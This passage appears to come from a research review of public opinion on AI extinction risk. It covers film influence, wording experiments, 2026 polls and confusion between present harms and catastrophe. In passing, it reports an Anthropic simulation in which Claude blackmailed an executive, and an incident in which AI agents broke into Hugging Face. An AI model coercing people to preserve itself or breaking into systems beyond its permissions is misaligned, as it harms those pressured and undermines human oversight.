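Films are the most obvious source of the image of the killer robot. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) studied their influence by interviewing 60 university students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23. The researchers excluded students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics and anyone working in information technology. They interviewed thirty students between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the other thirty between October 2024 and February 2025.

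The interviewers asked students to imagine a very negative and a very positive future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what the students expected to happen. The separation matters because a person can describe a robot war in detail without expecting one.

More than half of the students said that the negative future was easier to talk about than the positive one. Many thought first of *Terminator*. One student described everything in flames and people fighting robots, then added that this was probably from some film. About a third used a film as shorthand, and one simply answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their positive futures were vaguer. Students hoped for better health care and less housework, and their utopias often amounted to a smarter home. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap".

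Students drew on science fiction even when they did not like it or watch it. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked the genre, but 50 brought it up without being asked. Of the eight who said it had not influenced them, seven had mentioned it spontaneously. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," and another knew about AI takeovers from other people and from jokes on the internet.

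Students expected something much milder than the films depicted. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, and only six dismissed it as entirely unrealistic. Most thought the films exaggerated real problems and that a less extreme version of the plot could come true. They generally placed the extreme versions 100 to 200 years away, if they thought them possible at all.

Someone who reasons like this might accept that people could become too dependent on AI and still see no need for a law about loss of control this decade. Some people who rejected the extinction statement in Rethink Priorities' survey took the same "not yet" view. Vicsek and Pinter also point out that people may dismiss a real concern because it sounds like a film. A few of their students had even become more positive about AI in reaction to films they found too negative. But few people in the Rethink Priorities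 survey explicitly objected that the risk sounded like a film.

The British media researcher Jenny Kitzinger has more confidence in audiences. According to Vicsek and Pinter, her research on biotechnology in the United Kingdom found that most people did not treat films as a simple guide to what was likely to happen. They could interpret fiction thoughtfully, and a frightening plot did not necessarily turn them against the technology.

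The Budapest interviews support Kitzinger on expectations, since most of the students also discounted what they had seen in films. Unlike Kitzinger, Vicsek and Pinter argue that a plot can matter even when nobody believes it, because people need a picture of a good future before they can work toward one, and films had given these students pictures only of bad ones. The good futures in the interviews did lack detail, but the researchers didn't measure whether this made anyone less politically active. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of English-language research, describes science fiction's effect on lay people as complex and heavily dependent on context.

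Like other small interview studies, this one can't show how common a way of thinking is, especially among older people, who may be more anxious about AI and have probably seen fewer dystopias. It also can't show that films caused the imagination gap, because it had no comparison group of people who grew up without *Terminator*, and disaster may be easier to describe than contentment whatever the technology. The interviewers also asked about AI and robots together, which makes film robots a likely answer.

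### Human-like language

Journalists and companies often write that an AI system "thinks", "decides" or "hallucinates". Critics worry that such words make people overestimate what AI can do. The words might also encourage people to blame the machine instead of its makers for harm, or to fear that it will escape control.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 815 Americans who had no background in computer science. Each participant answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Four of the five reading packets were neutral explanations. The researchers wrote two about chatbot technology and two about recommendation systems such as Netflix's, one of each pair with human-like language and one without. For example, they wrote in one version that nobody understood how the models "think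 and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody understood "the mechanisms behind them".

The wording made almost no difference to beliefs about control. On a five-point scale, agreement with statements about humans losing control fell by an average of 0.52 points among readers of the human-like versions and 0.55 among readers of the plain ones. Agreement probably fell in both groups because the statements people rated after reading were more extreme. Before reading, they judged whether advanced AI might become harder to override, and afterward they judged whether humans might no longer be able to turn it off.

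Participants also ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various harms, and here too the wording had little or no effect. For loss of control, the Bayes factor was about seven, meaning the results were about seven times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had an effect of the size the researchers thought plausible. For responsibility, the Bayes factors ranged from 6.4 to 7.3.

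The case is weaker for chatbots alone. Their Bayes factor for loss of control was 1.9, which the researchers count as inconclusive. A single sitting is also weak evidence about the effect of reading such language every day for years. But the experiment gives campaigners little reason to expect that replacing "thinks" with "processes" in a leaflet will change readers' views of the danger.

### Autonomy and sentience

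The abilities a description gives an AI might matter more than the verbs it uses. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) separated two abilities that films usually combine: autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself, and sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. In four experiments, 2,702 Americans read about Corion, a fictional office assistant. The autonomous version could turn itself on and switch its goal from doing calculations to reading about the wind, while the sentient version felt intense pleasure at a cool breeze.

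Participants then rated how harmful AI in general might be, to future generations for example, and whether they supported bans on advanced AI.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect on perceived harm | Effect on support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: autonomy only | 254 | Increase (d = 0.28) | None detected |
| 2: sentience only | 256 | Increase (d = 0.32) | Increase (d = 0.30) |
| 3: both varied | 741 | Autonomy: increase, about 1% of variation; sentience: none detected | Autonomy: none detected; sentience: slight decrease |
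| 4: both varied, without the labels "autonomy" and "sentience" | 1,451 | Autonomy: increase, about 0.3% of variation; sentience: none detected | None detected for either |

The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. In the first experiment, the difference in perceived harm was about half a point on a seven-point scale.

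The second experiment suggests that sentience seemed threatening at first because people took it to imply autonomy. Those who read only that Corion had feelings also assumed that it was far more autonomous (d = 1.64). When the researchers specified both abilities, autonomy still increased perceived harm, but sentience no longer did. Pauketat and colleagues offer this as one explanation, but note that news about AI had also changed by the third experiment, which took place after ChatGPT's release.

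In these experiments, independent action raised perceived harm whether or not Corion had feelings, although many people say that AI must be conscious to be dangerous. A communicator may therefore be able to explain loss of control without first settling whether machines can feel. The effect is small, though, and shrank as the samples grew. It may also understate the reaction to a real system, because Corion did nothing menacing. The story also invited sympathy for Corion, whose boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

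In all four experiments, people who thought AI more harmful were also more likely to support bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. But making Corion autonomous raised perceived harm without raising support for bans. A survey that links worry to support for a policy is therefore weak evidence that more worry would increase support, since both can reflect a person's politics or general view of technology. The researchers asked only about bans, such as one on AI-enhanced humans, so the results don't show whether the same is true of testing or incident reporting.

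### Using chatbots

Hundreds of millions of people can now compare their idea of AI with a real chatbot. In the later Budapest interviews, students relied less on films and more on their own experience, and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Some thought ChatGPT's fluency made the films seem less far-fetched, while others thought using it showed how much the films exaggerated.

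Several students said their views had changed, but the two waves of interviews involved different people, and the news had also changed between waves. The interviews can't separate the effect of using a chatbot from the effect of hearing about chatbots everywhere.

Other researchers also find that the image of AI as a film robot is becoming less common, but they disagree about what is replacing it. Gambino, in *No tenemos que pensar en la IA como un Terminator* (Spanish for "We don't have to think of AI as a Terminator"), sees a shift toward viewing AI as a tool. *Discursively negotiating AI*, an analysis of posts in online communities, describes users who see the chatbot as a "creative partner". People who think of AI as a partner may worry that it will deceive them or that a child will grow attached to it. They could find an AI takeover even harder to imagine than people who still picture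 a film robot do.

### Memorable cases and warnings

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, a shortcut that psychologists call availability. A plane crash on the news can make flying seem more dangerous, although the odds have barely changed. Similarly, an incident such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face could make loss of control over AI seem more likely to people who had never thought about it.

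We found no experiment that tests whether AI danger seems more likely to people when examples come to mind easily (availability). Pauketat and colleagues cite research showing that what people learn about one AI's actions can affect their judgments of AI in general. The Budapest interviews, however, suggest that being easy to imagine is not enough to make something seem likely, since most of the students did not expect their vivid dystopias to happen. But those students had up to an hour to reflect. One said that *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner* came to mind first and that she rejected them only when she thought about it. Someone answering a poll in ten seconds may rely on the first image that comes to mind.

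News archives show which examples readers could have recalled. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Fast and Horvitz had paid workers label more than 8,000 paragraphs about AI from the New York Times between 1986 and 2016. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. The share of AI articles that mentioned fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the final years, but the workers found only 231 mentions in three decades. Fast and Horvitz treat the newspaper as a stand-in for public opinion, but it is better evidence of what readers could have encountered than of what they believed.

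Warnings from people who build AI might be especially convincing, because the speakers know the technology and seem to have little reason to criticize it. But listeners could also take such warnings as advertising for a powerful product. The closest thing to a test is the fifth packet in Hou and colleagues' experiment, which 97 people read. It contained excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of danger, and an Anthropic report on a simulation in which its model Claude blackmailed an executive.

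After reading it, participants rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower on a five-point scale. The result on loss of control was inconclusive. Agreement fell by 0.14 points, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 points among people who read the neutral packets and answered the same questions. The warnings may therefore have raised fears about control, although Hou and colleagues do not report a test of this comparison. The packet also mixed messengers, so the results don't show whether a warning from a company works better than one from an outside group. The researchers finished collecting answers in May 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and the warnings from AI company staff that September.

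The packet also lowered confidence in safety testing by 0.32 points, while confidence rose slightly among readers of the neutral packets. A person who doubts that tests can prevent harm might want stricter tests, a halt to development, or nothing because the situation seems hopeless, and Hou and colleagues did not ask which.

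## What surveys show about worry, and what they cannot show

Researchers use interviews to learn what people believe about AI danger and experiments to test what might change those beliefs, but they need polls to measure how many people are worried. American pollsters ran several in September 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, reports that 73 percent of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38 percent who were very concerned and 35 percent who were somewhat concerned. Another 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

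Earlier that month, people inside the industry had issued several warnings. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, though he judged current models low-risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the call, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026).

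### Polls taken after the warnings

The research company Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico on September 13–15, days after Amodei's essay. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent called the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity "almost certain", 20 percent called it significant and 26 percent moderate. Landymore adds that 22 percent saw a very small risk or none.

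CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) reports that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They were also optimistic about what AI could do for science and wanted to slow AI development without stopping it.

AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

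One person can hold several of these worries at once. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes one of the people polled, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota. His main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *Terminator*, in which robots "came back and killed everybody", and said he could do nothing to control where AI was going. A poll would count him as worried about both the trucks and the robots, but he did not say whether he thought the two were connected.

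When Quinnipiac asked which danger concerned people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. This fits the interviews in which people blamed technology's harms on bad actors. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about misuse. The answers don't quite support the "much", because the question did not measure how much more one danger worried people than the other. Someone who feared criminals slightly more than rogue agents counted the same as someone who dismissed the idea of rogue agents.

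### Did the warnings change opinion?

Pollsters can show whether opinion moved only by asking a question in the same words before and after an event, as Quinnipiac has done. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in March, 55 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025. By September the figure was 53 percent. On this measure, opinion soured well before Coxon resigned, and the warnings added nothing. But the question is about daily life, so someone who became afraid of extinction between March and September, and still found chatbots handy for recipes, could have given the same answer both times.

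The polling company YouGov found a larger change in opinion than Quinnipiac did. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports the results of its September 18–21 poll for The Economist. After the same warnings, YouGov also published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. The warnings could have made people see AI as riskier in general without changing their view of its everyday effects, which would explain why the two pollsters' results differed.

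Some of the change in mood came before the warnings. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026. Half said they were worried.

Filling the gaps by comparing different pollsters can be badly misleading. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71 percent of Americans held that view in a May 2026 Economist/YouGov poll. AP-NORC's figure in late September was 64 percent. Differences in wording and sampling are a likelier explanation for the drop than people becoming more relaxed over a summer in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic researcher quit in protest.

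The Annenberg Public Policy Center could provide a better test by repeating the core questions in its *AI W38 Topline* (2026), which about 1,330 adults answered in February and March and about 1,320 in June and July. It would then have two readings from before the warnings to compare with one from after. Even a clear rise would not show that the warnings caused it, since the Hugging Face break-in in July and the midterm election campaign, in which data centers were a prominent issue, could also have contributed.

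### A gap opens between liberals and conservatives

Since 2023, YouGov has repeatedly asked people how concerned they are that AI will end the human race. On April 3, 2023, 46 percent of 20,810 adults chose one of the top two answers (YouGov, 2023). That November, 43 percent of 1,989 adults did. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that the figure was 36 percent among 1,110 adults in late 2024. So concern about extinction seems to have fallen for a time after ChatGPT became familiar.

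By September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity had risen again among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts it at 61 percent, up from 42 percent in 2023. Among conservatives it was 44 percent, compared with 45 percent in 2023.

Other September polls also found Democrats more worried than Republicans, though the gap varied. In the Economist/YouGov poll, 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans. AP-NORC found that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. The gap was smaller in the Politico poll, where 70 percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60 percent of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. The two groups were equally likely to call destruction almost certain.

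The gap probably began to open before September. In March 2026, when YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned. But an October 2025 study by Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. That study combined 16 worries, so a divide over one of them might not show in the total.

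A likely reason for the divide is that people take cues from politicians they support. Trump opposes slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage. In late 2024, before he returned to office, Rutgers found Democrats more confident than Republicans that AI would act in the public interest. None of these polls tests this explanation, and Democrats may have changed their minds for other reasons, such as distrust of the people who own the companies. However, AP-NORC found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to human control.

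Using AI does not appear to make people less worried about it. In an early YouGov survey, 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. In the late-2024 survey, 49 percent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36 percent of everyone surveyed. Rutgers found that 48 percent of daily users described themselves as worried, about the same as everybody else. These figures count against the idea that worry about extinction comes mostly from people who have never tried AI. They don't show that using a chatbot makes anyone afraid, because frequent users also differ from other people in age and occupation.

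### Distrust of companies and politicians

Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Of all respondents, 45 percent had no trust at all and 29 percent answered "not so much". Only 3 percent trusted them a lot.

About half of the people in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing meant to make AI products look more powerful or important. These results are compatible with Quinnipiac's, because a person can believe that an executive is honestly frightened of a product and trust him less for continuing to build it. Coxon made a similar accusation when he left Anthropic. According to Landymore, he said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone, and that the company was gambling with people's lives.

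Politicians do little better. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democratic Party more to handle AI, 21 percent the Republican Party and 39 percent neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would do a better job. Thirty-one percent approved of Trump's handling of AI.

Because of this distrust, many people will doubt a company's announcement that its new system has passed in-house safety tests, whatever the tests found. The distrust may also be one reason 86 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

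### How the public and experts weigh risk against benefit

Polls about the dangers of AI usually leave out what people hope to gain from it. Philipp Brauner and colleagues measured both in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024). They asked 1,110 people in Germany and 119 academic AI experts about 71 things AI might do or bring about. Participants rated how likely, risky and beneficial each one was, and how good or bad it was overall.

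The experts considered the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did, and judged them more favorably overall. The researchers then calculated how closely the overall judgments followed the ratings of risk and benefit. Risk counted about half as much as benefit for the public and about a third as much for the experts.

Suppose, for example, that the public and the experts both give an AI system for reading X-rays 60 points for benefit and 60 for risk. Under these weights, the public would subtract half the risk score from the benefit score and arrive at 30, while the experts would subtract a third and arrive at 40. Both groups would approve of the system, but the experts would like it more even though both groups saw the same risk and benefit. In reality, the experts also saw less risk and more benefit, which widened the gap.

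Explaining the risks to either group would therefore not be enough to bring them together, because they also disagree about how much a given risk should count. The weight people give to risks and benefits also helps explain how they can worry about AI and still not want to stop it, as CBS News found in the United States. Someone who rates the risk as high may also rate the benefit as high, and the benefit counts for more.

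The weights are limited evidence about catastrophe. They summarize judgments across 71 scenarios, many of them about ordinary uses such as health care and work, and people probably weigh risk against benefit differently when the risk is extinction. Research on the affect heuristic has also found that people who see more benefit in a technology tend to see less risk in it, which makes it hard to say how much each rating contributes. And Brauner and colleagues collected their answers about two years before the September 2026 warnings.

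### What counts as being worried

Two American polls taken 11 days apart in 2023 show how much poll results depend on the question. On April 3, YouGov found that 46 percent of adults were concerned about AI ending the human race. On April 14, Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 adults, partly to replicate and extend YouGov's recent work, and asked how likely extinction from AI was. An estimated 9 percent thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 percent within 50 years.

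Both results can be right, because concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Homeowners insure against fire without expecting one, and a person who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent can truthfully say both that extinction is unlikely and that the possibility is very concerning. Reporters who write that 46 percent of people "expect" AI to end humanity have confused concern with expectation. People make the same mistake when they take a low estimate of probability as proof that the public doesn't care.

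Pollsters also bring up the danger themselves, which careful interviewers try to avoid, and respondents face no consequences for agreeing. In the same early YouGov survey that compared users with non-users, 44 percent of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 25 percent said the same of an alien invasion.

Fewer people name AI when they have to choose among threats. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 adults picked up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war came first with 55 percent, followed by climate change with 34 percent, a pandemic with 26 percent and an asteroid with 22 percent. Robots or AI got 16 percent and aliens got 2 percent. The low figure for AI does not mean that fear of it had collapsed since the earlier survey, because respondents who considered AI the fourth most likely cause had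 no way to say so. The limit of three also reversed the usual party gap, with 18 percent of Republicans and 12 percent of Democrats choosing AI. Most Democrats chose climate change, which only 12 percent of Republicans picked, and so had fewer choices left for AI.

People also agree with statements that seem to conflict. YouGov polled 1,770 adults for Yahoo in October 2025, and Android Central reported in its headline that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. In the same poll, 61 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If the headline is accurate, at least a tenth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. They may have thought the two were consistent, since terrorists might destroy humanity with an AI no cleverer than a person. Or they may have found each statement plausible as it came up. We can't tell which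 from the poll, because nobody asked them to explain.

The answers a survey offers also affect its results. The Politico poll produced headlines about a majority because it offered "moderate" as a level of risk. Without the 26 percent who chose that answer, the share is 37 percent. Quinnipiac's statement that AI "could potentially" threaten survival sets an even lower bar, since people who think the danger is remote can still be somewhat concerned about it. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys, notes that the balance between concern and optimism varies between surveys, and that many people express both.

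*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Of those polled, 27 percent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. The table lists this figure with the others.

| What people said | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | 73% |
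| At least a moderate risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | Public First for Politico, September 2026 | 63% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, April 2023 | 46% |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | YouGov, August 2025 | 16% |
| AI is among my two most important issues | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 6% |

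The last row measures salience, meaning how high an issue ranks among the things people care about and act or vote on. Salience was low even among the 27 percent of voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Roughly 7 percent of them named AI as one of their top two issues, compared with 6 percent of voters in general, so this belief made almost no difference to whether people treated AI as a political priority.

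Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives. He expects opinion to shift quickly if that happens, and compares AI to abortion. Polls had shown that ending Roe v. Wade would be unpopular, but they did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. Another possible explanation is that some people said "likely" without meaning much by it. Others, like the truck driver in Minnesota, may see no point in voting on something they feel they can't influence. A list of only two issues also leaves little room for AI in a country worried about prices and health care. The poll took place before the September warnings, so the 6 percent may be out of date.

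Opinion about AI and jobs shows a similar gap between concern for the country and concern for oneself. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, 62 percent of Americans thought AI would destroy more jobs than it created. Among employed Americans, 22 percent were very or fairly worried about losing ground to AI in their own jobs.

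## Whether people merge present harms with catastrophe

The truck driver in the AP-NORC poll brought up both self-driving trucks and *Terminator*. He may think the trucks are a first step toward machines taking over, he may see two unrelated dangers, or he may never have considered how they relate.

Merging, or treating present harms and catastrophic risk as one danger, can take at least four forms. The table gives an invented example of each and what a researcher would look for.

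| Form | Example | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion | "Ban deepfakes and the machines can't take over" | The person expects a remedy for one danger to work on another, and can't say how | The person matches each remedy to the danger it addresses |
| Shared feeling | A father reads about a chatbot and a suicidal teenager, then rates extinction as likelier | News about one danger raises worry about an unrelated one, though he explains the two differently | Worry about the unrelated danger stays the same |
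| Continuity | "Once the hospital runs on AI, nobody will dare switch it off" | The person names a causal link, and worries less about catastrophe if persuaded that the link doesn't hold | The person names no link, or losing the link changes nothing |
| Combined message | A leaflet that opens with voice-cloning fraud and ends with extinction | The text presents both dangers, and its writers meant it to | The text covers one danger, or mentions the other in passing |

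A combined message is written, while the other forms of merging happen in people's minds. A reader of the leaflet might come away confused, generally uneasy, or convinced that fraud leads to catastrophe. Any of these readers could tick "very concerned" for every danger in a poll, so telling them apart takes follow-up questions or an experiment.

### The ozone hole and the greenhouse effect

The best documented case of confusion comes from climate change. Around 1990, Americans heard about two problems in the atmosphere. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers had put in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. Separately, carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas was trapping heat. The remedy for the ozone hole was to replace CFCs, and the main remedy for warming was to burn less fuel.

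Kempton's *American Lay Conceptions of Global Warming* describes 14 long interviews, two of them pilot interviews, conducted mostly in a township bordering Trenton, New Jersey. Of the 12 people in the main interviews, ten had heard of the greenhouse effect, but what they had heard was often about ozone. One man asked whether the greenhouse effect was "the ozone layer" and went on to talk about pressurized cans. Even a college graduate who discussed the subject with scientists said, in a pilot interview, that burning fossil fuels changes the climate by making the ozone layer disappear.

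Kempton saw this confusion form during an interview. An interviewee, called John in the paper, said he had heard nothing about the greenhouse effect, so the interviewers explained it. They mentioned the greenhouse effect about eight times and ozone only once, to say they wouldn't be discussing it. When they asked him shortly afterward about cars that did not cause the greenhouse effect, he replied that gasoline makers had already changed their formula to "cut down the ozone effect".

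Kempton attributes this to people fitting a new problem into ideas they already had. One was ozone. Another was ordinary air pollution, which led people to suggest filters and stricter pollution controls. Some remembered from school that trees make oxygen and feared that cutting down forests would leave nothing to breathe. Others compared a few degrees of warming with the difference between summer and winter and thought it sounded small.

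These pictures affected which policies people found sensible. According to Kempton, lay people thought a carbon or fuel tax, which analysts favored, was ineffective and unfair. Kempton also argued that politicians could take advantage of the misunderstanding. The federal government was planning to plant many trees while doing nothing about energy, which made more sense politically than scientifically.

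Bostrom, Morgan and colleagues, who developed the mental models method, then studied the same subject. *What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?* (1994) reports interviews in which people tended to confuse ozone depletion with the greenhouse effect and often named spray cans as a main cause of warming. Interviewees expected warming to cause more skin cancer, which is an effect of ozone loss, and mostly proposed general pollution control as a remedy.

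In a follow-up study, Read, Bostrom and colleagues (1994) gave 177 well-educated people a questionnaire based on the interviews. The errors they considered most critical were confusing climate change with ozone depletion and having difficulty telling actions that address climate change from good environmental practice in general.

The idea of banning aerosol spray cans to stop global warming had some basis, because CFCs also trap heat. But the United States had already banned CFCs for nonessential uses, including as spray-can propellants, and Morgan (1997), in *Public Perception, Understanding, and Values*, notes that respondents seemed largely unaware of this.

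### How far the confusion faded

In 2009 researchers gave the questionnaire to a similarly well-educated group. *Now What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?* (Reynolds, Bostrom and colleagues, 2010) found that this group rarely mentioned ozone depletion as a cause of warming, unlike the 1992 respondents, and was far more likely to name energy use. They had also begun to distinguish measures that address climate change from generally good environmental practices. The remedies people suggested in interviews changed too. In 2008 only 9 percent of interviewees volunteered reducing pollution as a way for the United States to address climate change, according to *Got gas?* (Bostrom, Crosman and colleagues).

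A national survey from the same period had much less encouraging results. *Large gaps found in public understanding of climate change* (2010), a report on research at Yale University, says large majorities of Americans wrongly thought the ozone hole and spray cans cause global warming. Nearly 70 percent said banning aerosol cans would reduce warming, according to On Wisconsin's *Climate 101*.

The repeat survey sampled educated people, while the Yale survey sampled the whole country. Their questions also differed, and someone who would never mention spray cans unprompted can still agree that banning them would help.

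Open-ended interviews with a national sample suggest that people still confused ozone depletion with climate change. *Indiscriminate, irrelevant, and sometimes wrong* (Fleming, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) reports 77 telephone interviews from the winter of 2016–17, in which nearly a third of participants mentioned ozone depletion. Many of them saw it as the direct cause of climate change, while others thought it was an effect. Only one person pointed out that the two are commonly confused. Fleming and colleagues warn against counting every remark that blamed "air pollution" as an error, because some people explicitly included carbon dioxide in the term.

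News coverage may have helped cause the confusion between the ozone hole and global warming. Teaching material from the Open University argues that people turn repeated associations into causal links, and quotes an ITV News report about a satellite "studying things like the hole in the ozone layer and global warming". The report's wording is accurate, but a viewer who often heard the two problems mentioned together could reasonably conclude that one caused the other. A message that combines AI's present harms with catastrophe could create similar confusion, so its writer would have to explain how fraud or job loss relates to catastrophe, or say that it doesn't.

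People can also be wrong about how long they have to fix a problem. Common air pollution typically clears from the atmosphere in hours or days, while carbon dioxide lasts for hundreds of years. Dryden, Morgan and colleagues (2018), in *Public Perceptions of How Long Air Pollution and Carbon Dioxide Remain*, found that respondents thought both last for decades. About a quarter thought people could stop climate change once it happened. That approach works for smog, which clears soon after factories stop producing it, but not for carbon dioxide.

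There is little evidence of similar confusion about AI. The closest example in the surveys is the Rethink Priorities respondent who took content filters, which are meant to stop offensive answers, as proof that companies control everything AI does. A company can usually correct an offensive chatbot after people complain, but it might not get another chance if a system escapes its control.

Researchers could test this better by giving people a list of measures, such as age checks for chatbots, labels on fake videos and limits on what AI agents can access, and asking which dangers each would reduce. They would also have to ask how each measure would work, since people may agree with whatever a survey suggests.

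### The argument that catastrophe is a distraction

People who can tell the dangers apart may still lack the time or energy to care about both. Researchers use the phrase "finite pool of worry" for the idea that concern about one problem crowds out concern about another. Some researchers have suggested the 2008 financial crisis as one possible reason that public concern about climate change later fell.

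Many critics of the AI industry expect talk of extinction to crowd out concern about present harms. In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued that ranking hypothetical catastrophes above existing harms diverts money and legislators' attention. The AI researcher Blake Richards and three colleagues suggested that this could happen because people and institutions can attend to only so much at once and take cues from each other about what deserves attention. Executives have used the argument too, including Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who warned that speculative predictions could crowd out more immediate challenges.

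In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) accuses AI companies of creating the distraction on purpose. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by calling for more research, while AI executives, on this account, talk about the end of civilization, which makes current problems look small and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it. Kayser-Bril notes that some executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, when Europe was negotiating its AI Act, but that none of them paused. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and praised voluntary rules. A few months later, Kayser-Bril writes, she pushed to water down much of the act.

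This sequence is consistent with a deliberate strategy, but also with ordinary lobbying by companies that disliked the act. That lobbying could have succeeded without any talk of extinction. An executive might also sincerely fear a catastrophe and still not want to be the only one to pause.

Others reply that the worries can coexist or even strengthen each other. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, compared the quarrel to geothermal engineers being angry at scientists who work on carbon capture. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and well-known critic of AI hype, once made the distraction argument but has since said he was wrong. He distinguishes two versions of it, one about individual opinions and the other about the coalitions that influence policy. He thinks people who campaign on bias and those who campaign on extinction have often benefited from each other's efforts, though they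 have generally been unwilling to work together.

A recession and climate change compete for attention as separate subjects. Two dangers from AI might not compete in the same way, because a story about one could remind people that the technology can be dangerous. Experiments can test whether this happens.

### Three experiments on crowding out

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim as it applies to individual opinions. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. No one took part in more than one experiment.

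The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines about AI in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ between groups in content but not in tone. One group read five items about existential threats, another five about immediate harms, and a third five about benefits. A control group read nothing.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. For capability, they rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each problem. The researchers realized that this question might mix likelihood and impact, so in the second study they added separate questions about whether the problem would happen within ten years and how significant it would be if it did.

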